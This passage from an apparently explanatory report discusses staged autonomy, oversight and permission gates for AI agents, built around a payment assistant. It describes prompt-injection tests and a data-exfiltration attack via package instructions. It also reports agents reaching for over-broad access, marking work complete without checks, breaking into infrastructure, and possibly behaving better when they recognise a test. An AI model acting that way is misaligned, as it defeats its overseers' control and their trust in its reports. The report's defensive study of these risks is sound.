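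In the other test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 ways of planting instructions in material that the agent reads, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. The models resisted almost all the attacks on their own, which left the classifier little to stop, so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

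Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop one attack he describes. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a second tool, which steals data. The command looks like normal preparation, much like the commands in the tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues. He would therefore keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

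Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. The study in which people caught so little tested quick decisions on one prompt among dozens, which is a different task from setting aside time to review a single important change. Nobody has measured how much better people do under those conditions.

### Dividing the work

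Fixed rules should decide anything that code can settle by comparing recorded values. For the payment assistant, this includes the account number, the €2,000 cap and the daily total. A classifier would only add errors to these decisions. Rules can also ban actions that are almost never worth the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that engineers at the driverless-car company Nuro ban the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. The classifier decides only what those rules leave open.

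A classifier suits frequent actions whose acceptability depends on meaning, as long as the firm can tolerate an occasional miss. One of Anthropic's agents was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch, which would have been hard to cover with a rule written in advance. A classifier could review the payment assistant's routine replies to suppliers. It should have the information its decisions depend on, such as which prices are public, provided that neither the agent nor outsiders can alter the source.

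A person should decide the few cases where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, or where only that person knows what they meant. In Vorwerck's examples, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every tool call himself when working on production systems, and a manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A vendor chose these customers as examples, so they illustrate the practice but don't show how well it works.

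The reviewer also needs more than a command and an "approve" button. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. If a supplier asks the firm to pay a new account, the approval request could show the old and new account numbers side by side, and the clerk could call the supplier on a phone number already in the register before approving the change.

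## What an agent may do at each stage of deployment

A firm could run the same payment assistant, with the same model, at the advisory, approval or bounded stage. The stages differ mainly in who can send money and how the firm discovers mistakes.

### The payment assistant at three stages

| | Advisory | Approval | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the bank credentials | The clerk | The payment service | The payment service |
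| What the gate enforces | Limits on what the agent may read and send | A match with the approved payment, plus the €2,000 and €5,000 limits | The same two limits, plus standing rules about payees and invoices |
| What a person sees | A draft of every payment | A request to approve every payment | Escalated cases, the log and the bank statement |
| How a mistake shows itself | The clerk notices a wrong draft, or a wrong payment appears under the clerk's name | The user notices a wrong detail, or a wrong payment appears with a valid approval | The gate refuses the payment, or someone finds it afterwards |
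| Largest possible loss | Whatever the clerk's own bank limits allow | Everything the limits allow, if the user approves it all | Everything the limits allow until someone stops the agent |

At the advisory stage, the assistant drafts the payment for invoice 4471 and a clerk enters it on the bank's website. Without the payment tool, the assistant still isn't purely advisory if it can send emails, because it could tell a supplier the firm's negotiating limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) notes that actions that only handle information may also need control, since they can disclose data or use up resources. The firm should also keep the drafts, because otherwise the bank's records will show only the clerk's name and a model's error will look like a typing error.

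At the approval stage, the agent submits a fully prepared payment, and the gate holds it until someone approves it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for deployment, gives a hypothetical example in which an employee asks an agent to pay a registered vendor $75,000, but company policy requires a finance approver for anything above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but no instruction goes to the bank until the approver agrees. The same request then passes.

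An agent may be allowed to prepare a payment on its own but need approval to make it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose assistant may look up bills and prepare payments without asking, while the client approves each payment on the bank's own screen.

At the bounded stage, nobody approves invoice 4471 individually, so the gate has no account number from the user to compare with the one in the tool call. It has to use the supplier register instead, and anyone who can alter the register can redirect the payment. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, observe that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures come more often from errors in the design or specification. For example, if the firm forgot to write a rule against paying an invoice twice, the assistant could keep making duplicate payments until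 someone noticed.

The limit of €5,000 per supplier per day still permits a large loss. If the firm has *n* suppliers and takes *T* days to notice a problem, the assistant could wrongly pay out up to

€5,000 × *n* × *T*.

With 40 suppliers and five days, that is €1 million. An additional cap of €20,000 a day across all suppliers would reduce it to €100,000, and halving the time to detection would reduce that to €50,000. The approval stage has the same daily ceiling. Approval only makes a large loss less likely, and how much less depends on how carefully people review. The advisory stage can have a higher ceiling than either, because the assistant's limits don't apply to the clerk. If the assistant drafts a payment of €18,400 instead of €1,840, the clerk may be able to send it.

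### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the assistant handles live invoices, but the firm only records its decisions and compares them with what the staff did. The clerk decides without seeing the assistant's answer. The assistant cannot pay anyone at the advisory stage either, but there the clerk reads its draft and may act on it.

This affects both the risk and the evidence. Suppose the assistant names the wrong account for 20 of 1,000 invoices, and a clerk working alone would get them all right. A shadow run would reveal all 20 errors without causing any wrong payments. At the advisory stage, the clerk might correct five of the wrong drafts and accept the other 15. The firm would then make 15 wrong payments, and its records of corrections would suggest an error rate of 0.5% instead of 2%.

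A shadow run costs more, because the staff still do all the work. It also cannot test how the assistant deals with the results of its own actions. If the assistant would have paid half an invoice on Monday but the clerk paid all of it, the case the assistant sees on Tuesday results from the clerk's decision. A firm can use a shadow run alongside any stage. For example, an assistant that already pays small invoices alone could do a shadow run on larger ones.

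### Why advice is not harmless

The clerk who accepts most of the wrong drafts shows automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it properly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists each grade 50 breast X-rays. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

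| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust, as a usually reliable assistant would. These figures compare results for right and wrong suggestions, so they don't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone.

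Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for a language model in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who could use GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may check a model less carefully if they rarely find it wrong.

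Cuneo and colleagues therefore warn that a recommendation can have serious consequences even when the agent cannot carry it out. The firm can reduce the risk by having software check the clerk's payments too, comparing each account number with the register. This will catch a payment to 7742 whether the clerk mistyped the number or copied it from a bad draft.

### Earlier scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank introduced an influential ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater machines. At the lowest level, a person makes all the decisions. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6, it informs the person early enough for them to stop it. From level 7 upwards, it acts without waiting for the person,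 and these levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

The advisory stage corresponds to levels 2 to 4 and the approval stage to level 5. None of the three stages corresponds to level 6, but a firm could adopt it by having the assistant announce its payments at noon and send them at four o'clock unless someone objects. This takes less work than approving each payment, but it treats silence as consent, so every payment goes out if the clerk is on holiday.

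Sheridan and Verplank's levels don't specify limits on what the computer may do. A level 7 system could have a payment limit of €10 or none at all.

The standards body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, which include limits on where and when a system may operate. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4, it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could. An assistant at the bounded stage is closest to level 4 because it also works alone only within set limits.

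*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) compares its four stages, which run from assisted agents to "governed autonomy", with the development of self-driving cars. The comparison fits payments less well. A driver may have only seconds to react, but a payment can usually wait for a person to review it, so approving each action is practical for payments but not for steering.

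### Scales for AI agents

Several groups have proposed scales specifically for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil companies, define five Allowed Autonomy Levels. Cuneo and colleagues call theirs Risk-Aligned Independence Levels (RAIL). The table matches each scale to the three stages as closely as the scale's definitions allow.

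| Scale | Advisory | Approval | Bounded | Other levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | 1 (operator) | 1 or 4 (approver), depending on how often the agent asks | 4 or 5 (observer), if the agent also has enforced limits | 2 (collaborator) and 3 (consultant) mix the stages |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1–A5 | A2 | A3 | A3 for reversible actions; A4 and A5 | A1: carries out a single task on command |
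| Sure, 0–4 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 0: runs only in a sandbox |
| Shajari, A0–A4 | A1 | A2 | A3 and A4 | A0: only observes |
| Cuneo and colleagues, 0–4 | 1 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 0: finds and summarises information |

The same label can mean different things in different papers. An agent at Shajari's A1 level may propose a payment but cannot make one, while an agent at Zheng and colleagues' A1 level carries out a task when someone tells it to. Shajari wrote the A0 to A4 levels for trading agents and does not present them as universal.

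Zheng and colleagues place execution on command (A1) below recommendation because their levels rise with the agent's independence and the scope of its work. They reason that a person who orders a single task can correct the result, whereas bad advice can harm a wider decision. This makes sense for one of their A1 examples, a pattern-recognition model that returns a result when called. It makes less sense for payments, because an assistant that sends €1,840 on command can lose the money, and the person who gave the command may not get it back. Their procedure for choosing a level also treats A1 as the most cautious option, so a firm that followed it mechanically could decide that recommending payments was too risky and let the assistant execute them instead.

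The scales also differ over approval. In Zheng and colleagues' summary of the five user roles, an approver steps in only when the consequences are high. An example could be the user of a payment assistant that reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments alone, but asks before it pays. The assistant would be at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and at level 2 on Sure's, which goes up to 4. Feng and colleagues measure how little the user takes part in the work, while Sure's lower levels depend on what the agent can change without approval.

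The top levels differ even more. Sure's level 4 mainly adds stronger monitoring and evidence to level 3, while Shajari's A4 lets the agent delegate some of its authority to other agents. At Zheng and colleagues' A5, people set policies in advance and the agent makes decisions within them. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the user watches and intervenes only in extreme cases, for example with an emergency shutdown. This level specifies the user's role but not the agent's limits, so it could cover both bounded and unbounded execution.

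A level number is therefore a poor basis for a contract or a safety rule unless it comes with a list of permitted actions. Cuneo and colleagues treat their levels as a summary, and their binding document is an "operating envelope", which lists the permitted and prohibited actions, the required approvals and the conditions for stopping the agent.

### Capability and permission

An agent's capability, or what it can do, is distinct from its authority, or what the firm allows it to do. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an employee who could easily complete a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. They object that scales modelled on driving automation often combine the two in a single progression. Their method rates capability separately, from C1 to C5, before the firm decides how much authority to grant. When they applied it to a data engineering agent in their own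 company, they rated the agent as highly capable but deliberately restricted to a lower level of autonomy.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which depends partly on the tools it can use. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent might have a browser, a command line and an email account but ask the user before each step. The second agent could cause far more harm if it stopped asking.

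A model told in its prompt to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a valid order to buy shares, as Shajari notes. An agent may also lack permission for an action that an outside system would carry out. For example, a broker may offer an account a large loan when its owner has forbidden the agent to borrow.

So installing a better model in the payment assistant should not by itself raise the €2,000 cap. The new model may read invoices more accurately, but the firm still has to decide whether its suppliers, controls and tolerance for loss justify a higher limit.

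Limited capability does not always call for limited autonomy. A bank's standing order involves no reasoning, yet people let it pay their rent every month because the amount and payee are fixed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table sets a maximum level of autonomy for each capability level, so a system that only returns results when called cannot go above A1. That ceiling is reasonable for open-ended work but too strict for a simple task with tight limits.

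### Authority for each kind of action

The payment assistant does several jobs with very different risks. If the firm gives the whole agent one level, it has to choose between slowing down harmless work and leaving dangerous work unsupervised. It can avoid this by setting the level separately for each kind of action, for example:

| Kind of action | Authority |
|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to orders | Bounded: may act alone on this firm's records |
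| Pay a known supplier up to €500 | Bounded: may act alone within the daily limits |
| Pay a known supplier €500 to €2,000 | Approval: a user confirms the account and amount |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Advisory: may suggest a change, which a clerk verifies by phone and enters |
| Approve its own requests or raise its limits | Prohibited |

In Shajari's framework, a trading agent's authority specifies which actions it may take, with which accounts and assets, up to what value and with whose approval. In one example, the agent may place orders worth up to $20,000 on its own but needs a person's approval for larger ones. In another, it may trade shares in three named companies but not options or futures. Cuneo and colleagues similarly keep separate conditions for each action when a workflow includes several kinds.

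A single number also cannot rank every pair of permissions. Shajari treats one set of permissions, *A*, as no wider than another, *B*, only if it is no more permissive in any respect. Every request that *A* allows must then also be allowed under *B*:

{*q* : *A* allows *q*} ⊆ {*q* : *B* allows *q*}.

Suppose *A* lets an agent pay ten named suppliers up to €2,000 each, while *B* lets it pay any of the firm's 40 suppliers up to €500. Only *A* allows a €1,840 payment to one of the ten, and only *B* allows a €300 payment to one of the other 30. Neither set contains the other, so calling either one the higher level would be misleading.

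Separate permissions take more work to write, and they can be dangerous in combination. An assistant that may both edit the supplier register and pay registered suppliers on its own can pay anyone by adding them to the register first. Cuneo and colleagues therefore require the firm to assess the whole set of permissions, including the order in which the agent might use them and the total amount at risk. In the table above, the assistant cannot redirect a payment by changing the register itself, because a clerk has to verify and enter any new bank details.

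## Moving an agent between stages: evidence, promotion and withdrawal

Suppose the payment assistant may pay known suppliers up to €500 without approval, while a user must approve payments from €500 to €2,000. After a few good months, the finance manager wants to stop requiring approval for the larger payments. The firm should have written down beforehand what evidence would justify this promotion and what would reverse it, because otherwise the decision will depend on how people feel about the assistant at the time.

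### A rule for promotion

For the larger payments, the firm might require all of the following:

- The assistant has passed a fixed set of tests, including invoices with planted instructions and invoices that nobody should pay.
- It has handled a set number of live invoices in a shadow run without choosing a wrong payment.
- Its record with smaller payments contains no unexplained incident.
- The finance manager has authorised the change by name.

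The tests can cover attacks that are rare in ordinary work, while the shadow run covers the firm's own invoices. Of these inputs, only the incident record comes from payments the assistant actually made. The manager can refuse for reasons no trial would reveal, such as the firm being too short of cash to afford a loss this quarter.

It would be a mistake to combine these inputs into a single score. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compares the two approaches for individual actions by a coding agent. Under a scoring rule, an action goes ahead if

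Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub> < *τ*,

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if warning sign *i* is present and 0 otherwise, *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight and *τ* is the threshold. A serious warning can therefore pass if it is the only one. In 174 constructed cases, a scoring rule with example weights allowed 56 of the 63 actions that it should have blocked. Lowering the threshold to the smallest weight fixes this, but then any single warning stops the action, which is the same as requiring every condition separately.

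Requiring every condition to be met helps only with problems that the firm checks for. A model from another company wrote a further 124 cases without access to the rules, and the stricter approach still allowed 35 of the 79 faulty actions in them because no check covered their faults. In a promotion rule, thousands of clean invoices should not outweigh one unexplained payment to a wrong account, but an incident that nobody recorded will not block promotion.

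The agent's own reports should not count as evidence either. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real coding sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit. Agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing, 186 of them with no test or other proof since the edit. The unchecked work may well have been correct, but a record that treated every "complete" as a success would measure how often agents claim to succeed. The firm should count a payment as correct only after comparing it with the invoice, the register and the bank statement.

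### Promotion in "The Digital Apprentice"

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, express promotion as a formula. They apply it to each skill separately, so the assistant could match invoices to orders alone while people still approve its payments. Each skill is in one of four states:

| State | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people at work | Guide the agent |
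| L0 | Produce drafts in isolation | Review every draft |
| L1 | Prepare outputs for execution | Approve each one before it takes effect |
| L2 | Act alone, with monitoring | Step in for exceptions |

L0 corresponds to the advisory stage and L1 to the approval stage. L2 corresponds to the bounded stage only if the firm also enforces limits from outside the model.

An agent moves from observing to L0 as soon as a person authorises it. Later promotions depend on how often people correct its work. Let *W* be a window of consecutive outputs for one skill, and let *c*(*x*) be 1 if output *x* needed a correction and 0 if it did not. The correction rate is

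*ρ*(*W*) = (1/|*W*|) Σ *c*(*x*),

where the sum covers every output in the window. The agent moves up a state if:

- *ρ*(*W*<sub>t</sub>) < *ρ*(*W*<sub>t−3</sub>), so people correct it less often than they did three windows earlier;
- *ρ*(*W*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ *τ*<sub>corr</sub>, so the rate is also low in absolute terms;
- a large enough share of outputs reaches a minimum quality score, if the firm has a validated way of scoring them; and
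- a person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

Weber and Taneja don't give values for the window size or the limit on corrections. Suppose the firm chooses windows of 100 payments and a limit of 2%. If people correct 6, 4, 3 and 1 payments in four successive windows, the assistant qualifies, because the last window's correction rate of 1% is below both the first window's 6% and the limit.

But if people correct no payments in any window, the assistant stays at L1 indefinitely, because a correction rate of zero cannot improve. The simplest fix is to drop the improvement condition once the rate is below the limit.

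The formula can also promote an agent that has not improved. Suppose the assistant makes four errors in every 100 payments throughout, and the reviewer catches three of them in the first window but only one in the fourth. The correction rate falls from 3% to 1%, so both conditions on corrections hold, although only the reviewer's attention has changed. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend seeded checks, in which the firm occasionally inserts a draft with a known error. If the reviewer catches 5 of 20 such drafts and the correction rate is 1%, the true error rate is probably about 4%. The formula has no term for the results of these checks, so the firm would have to add them as another condition.

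The system demotes a skill without waiting for a person when the correction rate exceeds a set limit, or when incoming cases differ too much from those the agent has handled before. To return to its old state, the skill must meet the promotion conditions again and receive a new authorisation. This asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken promotion can cost the firm money, while a mistaken demotion only adds some approvals.

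At L2, however, the correction rate is a poor way to detect a rise in errors. People review only exceptions, so a wrong payment that nobody notices doesn't raise the rate. The firm could keep checking a random sample, but it would detect the rise slowly. At 40 payments a day, checking one in 20 means checking two a day. If the error rate rose to 5%, the first error would take ten working days on average to appear in the sample.

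Weber and Taneja measured the quality of answers in a pilot study, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge. They did not promote or demote any skill, so the study provides no evidence about the formula.

### Authority that depends on current conditions

Shajari's framework doesn't count corrections. The owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and evidence determines how much of that authority the agent has at any time. An item of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it belongs to

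*E*\*<sub>t</sub> = {*e* : *e* is valid at *t* and applicable to *X*<sub>t</sub>},

where *X*<sub>t</sub> describes the agent and its surroundings. Test results from a calm market may be genuine and recent, and therefore valid, yet not apply once the market becomes volatile. The evidence that counts supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely alone", and the owner's policy converts those claims into permissions.

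Shajari tested this with a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence supported live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered conditions that the evaluation had not covered, the software withdrew live trading, cut the maximum order to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose simulated trades. The agent itself stayed the same throughout the test, and the software restored its authority when the market returned to conditions that the evaluation had covered.

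Another test applied two owners' policies to the same evidence after the same change. The cautious policy ended live trading and set a limit of $1,000, while the other kept live trading with a limit of $5,000. Evidence alone therefore doesn't determine the right stage, because somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Shajari's software differs from "The Digital Apprentice" mainly in how authority returns. Weber and Taneja require a new human authorisation every time, whereas Shajari's software can restore authority below the ceiling by itself. Automatic recovery seems reasonable when the firm can measure the condition that caused the withdrawal, such as market volatility. After an unexplained wrong payment, the firm has no such condition to measure, so a person should investigate before authority is restored. Shajari tested only withdrawal and recovery, not the gradual expansion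 of an agent's authority as new evidence arrives.

### Gates for crisis mapping

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose a ladder for agents that turn satellite images into maps for emergency services. A confidently wrong flood map could send rescuers to the wrong place. The five rungs follow the user roles that Feng and colleagues defined, from operator to observer, and the agent climbs by passing a series of trials:

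| Trial | Setting | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some of them unanswerable | Consistent answers over repeated runs, and enough refusals to answer |
| Replay | Past emergencies from an archive | Maps within the service's quality tolerance |
| Shadow run | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Sustained agreement with analysts across types of event |
| Supervised use | The service's normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
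| Conditional autonomy | Low-consequence tasks only | None: the service withdraws autonomy on any drift |

The benchmark stage uses a stricter measure than average accuracy. Suppose an agent runs the same task *n* times and is right in *c* of the runs. The estimated chance that *k* runs would all be right is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. An assistant that reads an invoice correctly in four of five runs has an accuracy of 80%, but its estimated chance of being right three times in a row is only 4/10, or 40%. That matters for an agent that will meet the same kind of invoice every month.

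The unanswerable tasks test whether the agent stops when it should. An agent that is accurate on solvable tasks can still fail this test. In one of the benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did best on solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90%. For the payment assistant, an unanswerable task is an invoice with no account number, which it should not pay.

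Replay could be particularly useful to the firm because it has thousands of old invoices with known correct payments and can quickly run the assistant on all of them without risking any money. Invoices that the developers have already used to improve the assistant's instructions are less informative, so the firm should hold some back.

Angelidis and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to each emergency service. Of the twelve benchmark studies they reviewed, one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. They conclude that no mapping agent has formally passed even the first trial, and that only assistive roles are justified for now. This conclusion reflects both the agents' poor performance and the fact that nobody has run the right tests. The review was selective, and many of the models are no longer current.

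*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, likewise sets conditions for each of four levels, including the permitted tools, the required evidence and the duties for rollout and audit. At the "analyst" level, the agent mostly reads data and diagnoses faults. It must cite the tool output behind each finding and may not change anything without supervision.

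### What 300 clean payments show

Each of these schemes needs a number of trials. Suppose the assistant gets each payment wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

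The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean payments in a shadow run, the bound is 1%. An assistant with an error rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The assistant's actual error rate may be lower than 1%, or even zero.

If the firm then lets the assistant make 40 payments a day of up to €2,000, the expected loss could still be as high as

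40 × €2,000 × 1% = €800 a day.

The table assumes that every payment is for the maximum amount and that the firm recovers nothing from a wrong one.

| Clean payments | Working days needed, at 40 a day | Upper bound on error rate | Expected daily loss, up to €2,000 per payment | Expected daily loss, up to €500 per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5 | 1% | €800 | €200 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 0.1% | €80 | €20 |
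| 30,000 | 750 | 0.01% | €8 | €2 |

Another factor of ten would require 30,000 payments, which is impractical because it would take about three years. A lower cap reduces the possible loss immediately, so it makes sense to start with small payments and use their record as evidence for allowing larger ones.

A single error doesn't have to end the trial, but it raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need about 475 payments instead of 300 to reach 1%. The bound applies only if the firm set the trial's length in advance, so after fixing an error it must not reset the count to zero and keep going until it gets 300 clean payments in a row. If the fixes don't help and the assistant still gets 1% of payments wrong, it will produce such a run after about 1,940 payments on average, or less than ten weeks. A similar problem arises if the firm tests many skills at once. Of 20 skills with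 an error rate of 1% each, about one would pass a 300-case trial by luck.

### Why the true risk can be higher

The formula treats 300 payments as 300 separate pieces of evidence. But if they come from 15 suppliers, and the assistant reads either all of a supplier's invoices correctly or none of them, the firm has tested only 15 cases. The upper bound on the share of suppliers whose invoices the assistant misreads is then about 18%. An update to the model could also cause errors in many payments on the same day, which would be harder to catch early than independent errors spread over time.

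Attackers weaken the bound further because they choose their inputs. If one invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, a shadow run of 300 has a 6% chance of including one. A fraudster who finds wording that works will reuse it, so the rate of fraud in the trial does not predict the rate afterwards. The shadow run may also count a fraudulent payment as correct if the clerk and the assistant both took the account number from a register that the fraudster had altered. The firm has to test for attacks separately by planting them.

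The bound also covers only how often errors occur, not how much each one loses. At an error rate of 0.1%, the assistant would make a wrong payment about once every 25 working days, which is tolerable because payments are capped at €2,000. Suppose another agent could delete a customer database, at a cost of €1 million. Even after 3,000 clean trials, the expected loss could be €1,000 per action. No realistic trial would bring this down to an acceptable level, so the firm needs backups or a gate that forbids the deletion.

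### Agents that recognise a test

A trial is informative only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. By 2026, several AI developers had reported that their models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that behaves better when a task looks like a test will seem safer in a trial than it is.

In the worst case, the model recognises a share *r* of the trials and never fails in those. Only the remaining trials provide evidence, so the bound becomes

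3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*).

If the assistant recognises 90% of 300 trials as tests, only the other 30 count, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. In practice the firm cannot calculate the adjusted bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. An assistant that misreads account numbers will presumably misread them in a test too. The concern is greater for overreach and for a model that pursues its own goals, because the agent could then behave well under observation and badly later. If the prompt doesn't mention a trial and the simulated payment tool replies as the bank would, a shadow run is harder for the agent to recognise as a test than a benchmark is, because the invoices are real.

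An agent can also behave differently in tests and in live use even when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI found that a production harness and prompt can make agents far less likely to break into infrastructure. A firm should therefore test the complete assistant it plans to use, not just the model.

### When evidence expires

When the firm changes something it has tested, some of the old results may become irrelevant, but usually not all of them. The gate's tests, for example, don't depend on which model proposes the payments.

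| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Shadow runs and attack tests of the assistant | Tests of the payment cap and other fixed limits |
| New refund tool | Proof that every route to the bank passes through the gate; trials in which the tool was absent | Tests of how the gate handles ordinary payments |
| Suppliers in another country | Claims about accuracy on all invoices | Results for existing suppliers |
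| More stored memory | Possibly the shadow runs, even though nobody changed the assistant | Tests of the gate |

After a change of model, the firm should return the larger payments to the approval stage until the new model has its own record. Replaying old invoices can shorten this period. A better average score from the vendor is not a substitute for that record, because the new model may make different mistakes from the old one. Some of this can happen automatically. For instance, Zhou's certificates stop working when an agent's tools change.

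Stored memory is harder to handle because there is no obvious moment of change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that remembers earlier work changes from one week to the next. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods assume a more stable system. They recommend written expiry conditions, each with a named owner, and treat deployment as a decision that somebody has to keep making. For the payment assistant, the finance manager's authorisation could lapse after six months or as soon as the model or the tools change, whichever comes first.

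### How trust grows in practice

Most people who give agents more freedom don't follow a formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

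The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so interruptions are bound to become more important once those requests disappear. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users interrupted for different reasons, too. 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, some users may have just changed a setting they never liked. Those who reached 750 sessions had also chosen to keep using the product, and may have trusted it more from the beginning.

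This is a habit rather than a promotion rule, because no user had to collect evidence before switching approval off, and nothing switched it back on after a mistake. What looks like growing trust may be partly fatigue, since the testers in Anthropic's later study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Users also didn't appear to return to closer supervision when the model changed. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. If users had stopped relying on old evidence with each new model, turn length should have dipped at each release.

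Relying on habit may work well enough for programming because developers can test the code by running it. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will follow the same path, and notes that in law, medicine or finance the effort of checking an agent's output could slow the growth of trust. For example, a payment to account 7742 looks like any other successful transfer until the real supplier complains.

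### What has been tried on live work

None of the formal schemes described here comes with results from promoting an agent in live use. Weber and Taneja did not test their promotion formula in their pilot, Shajari used a simulated broker, and Zabolotnii used constructed cases. Angelidis and colleagues have designed a series of trials that no mapping agent has begun to pass, and they know of no published replay or shadow run of such an agent.

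Khan and Kumar K S used real sessions and propose autonomy levels that depend on evidence, but their prototype only observes agents and cannot change what they are allowed to do. Zheng and colleagues made a real decision about authority when they rated their own company's data engineering agent, but they set its level once and didn't test a rule for changing it.

The usage study therefore provides the most evidence from live work, but the people it studied followed no common rule. A firm that adopts a threshold such as 3,000 clean payments can justify it with the arithmetic above, but cannot yet point to other firms that used the same threshold and avoided losses.

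## The case for and against unbounded execution

Suppose the payment assistant has made 30,000 correct payments over three years. The firm could now raise the €2,000 cap. It could also move to unbounded execution by switching off the gate and giving the assistant the bank credentials.

### The argument for withholding it

The argument against switching off the gate has four premises about agents and one about acceptable risk:

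1. **Errors:** No known test or training method can rule out that an agent will one day take a seriously harmful action.
2. **Irreversibility:** Nobody can undo some of those actions.
3. **Speed:** An agent can finish such an action before a person has reviewed it.
4. **Narrow evidence:** A good record with limited authority does not show how an agent will behave with much wider authority.
5. **Acceptable risk:** An organisation should not accept a chance of unlimited, irreversible loss if it can cap the loss at a reasonable cost.

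The conclusion is that no organisation should let an agent take consequential actions without a limit enforced from outside the model.

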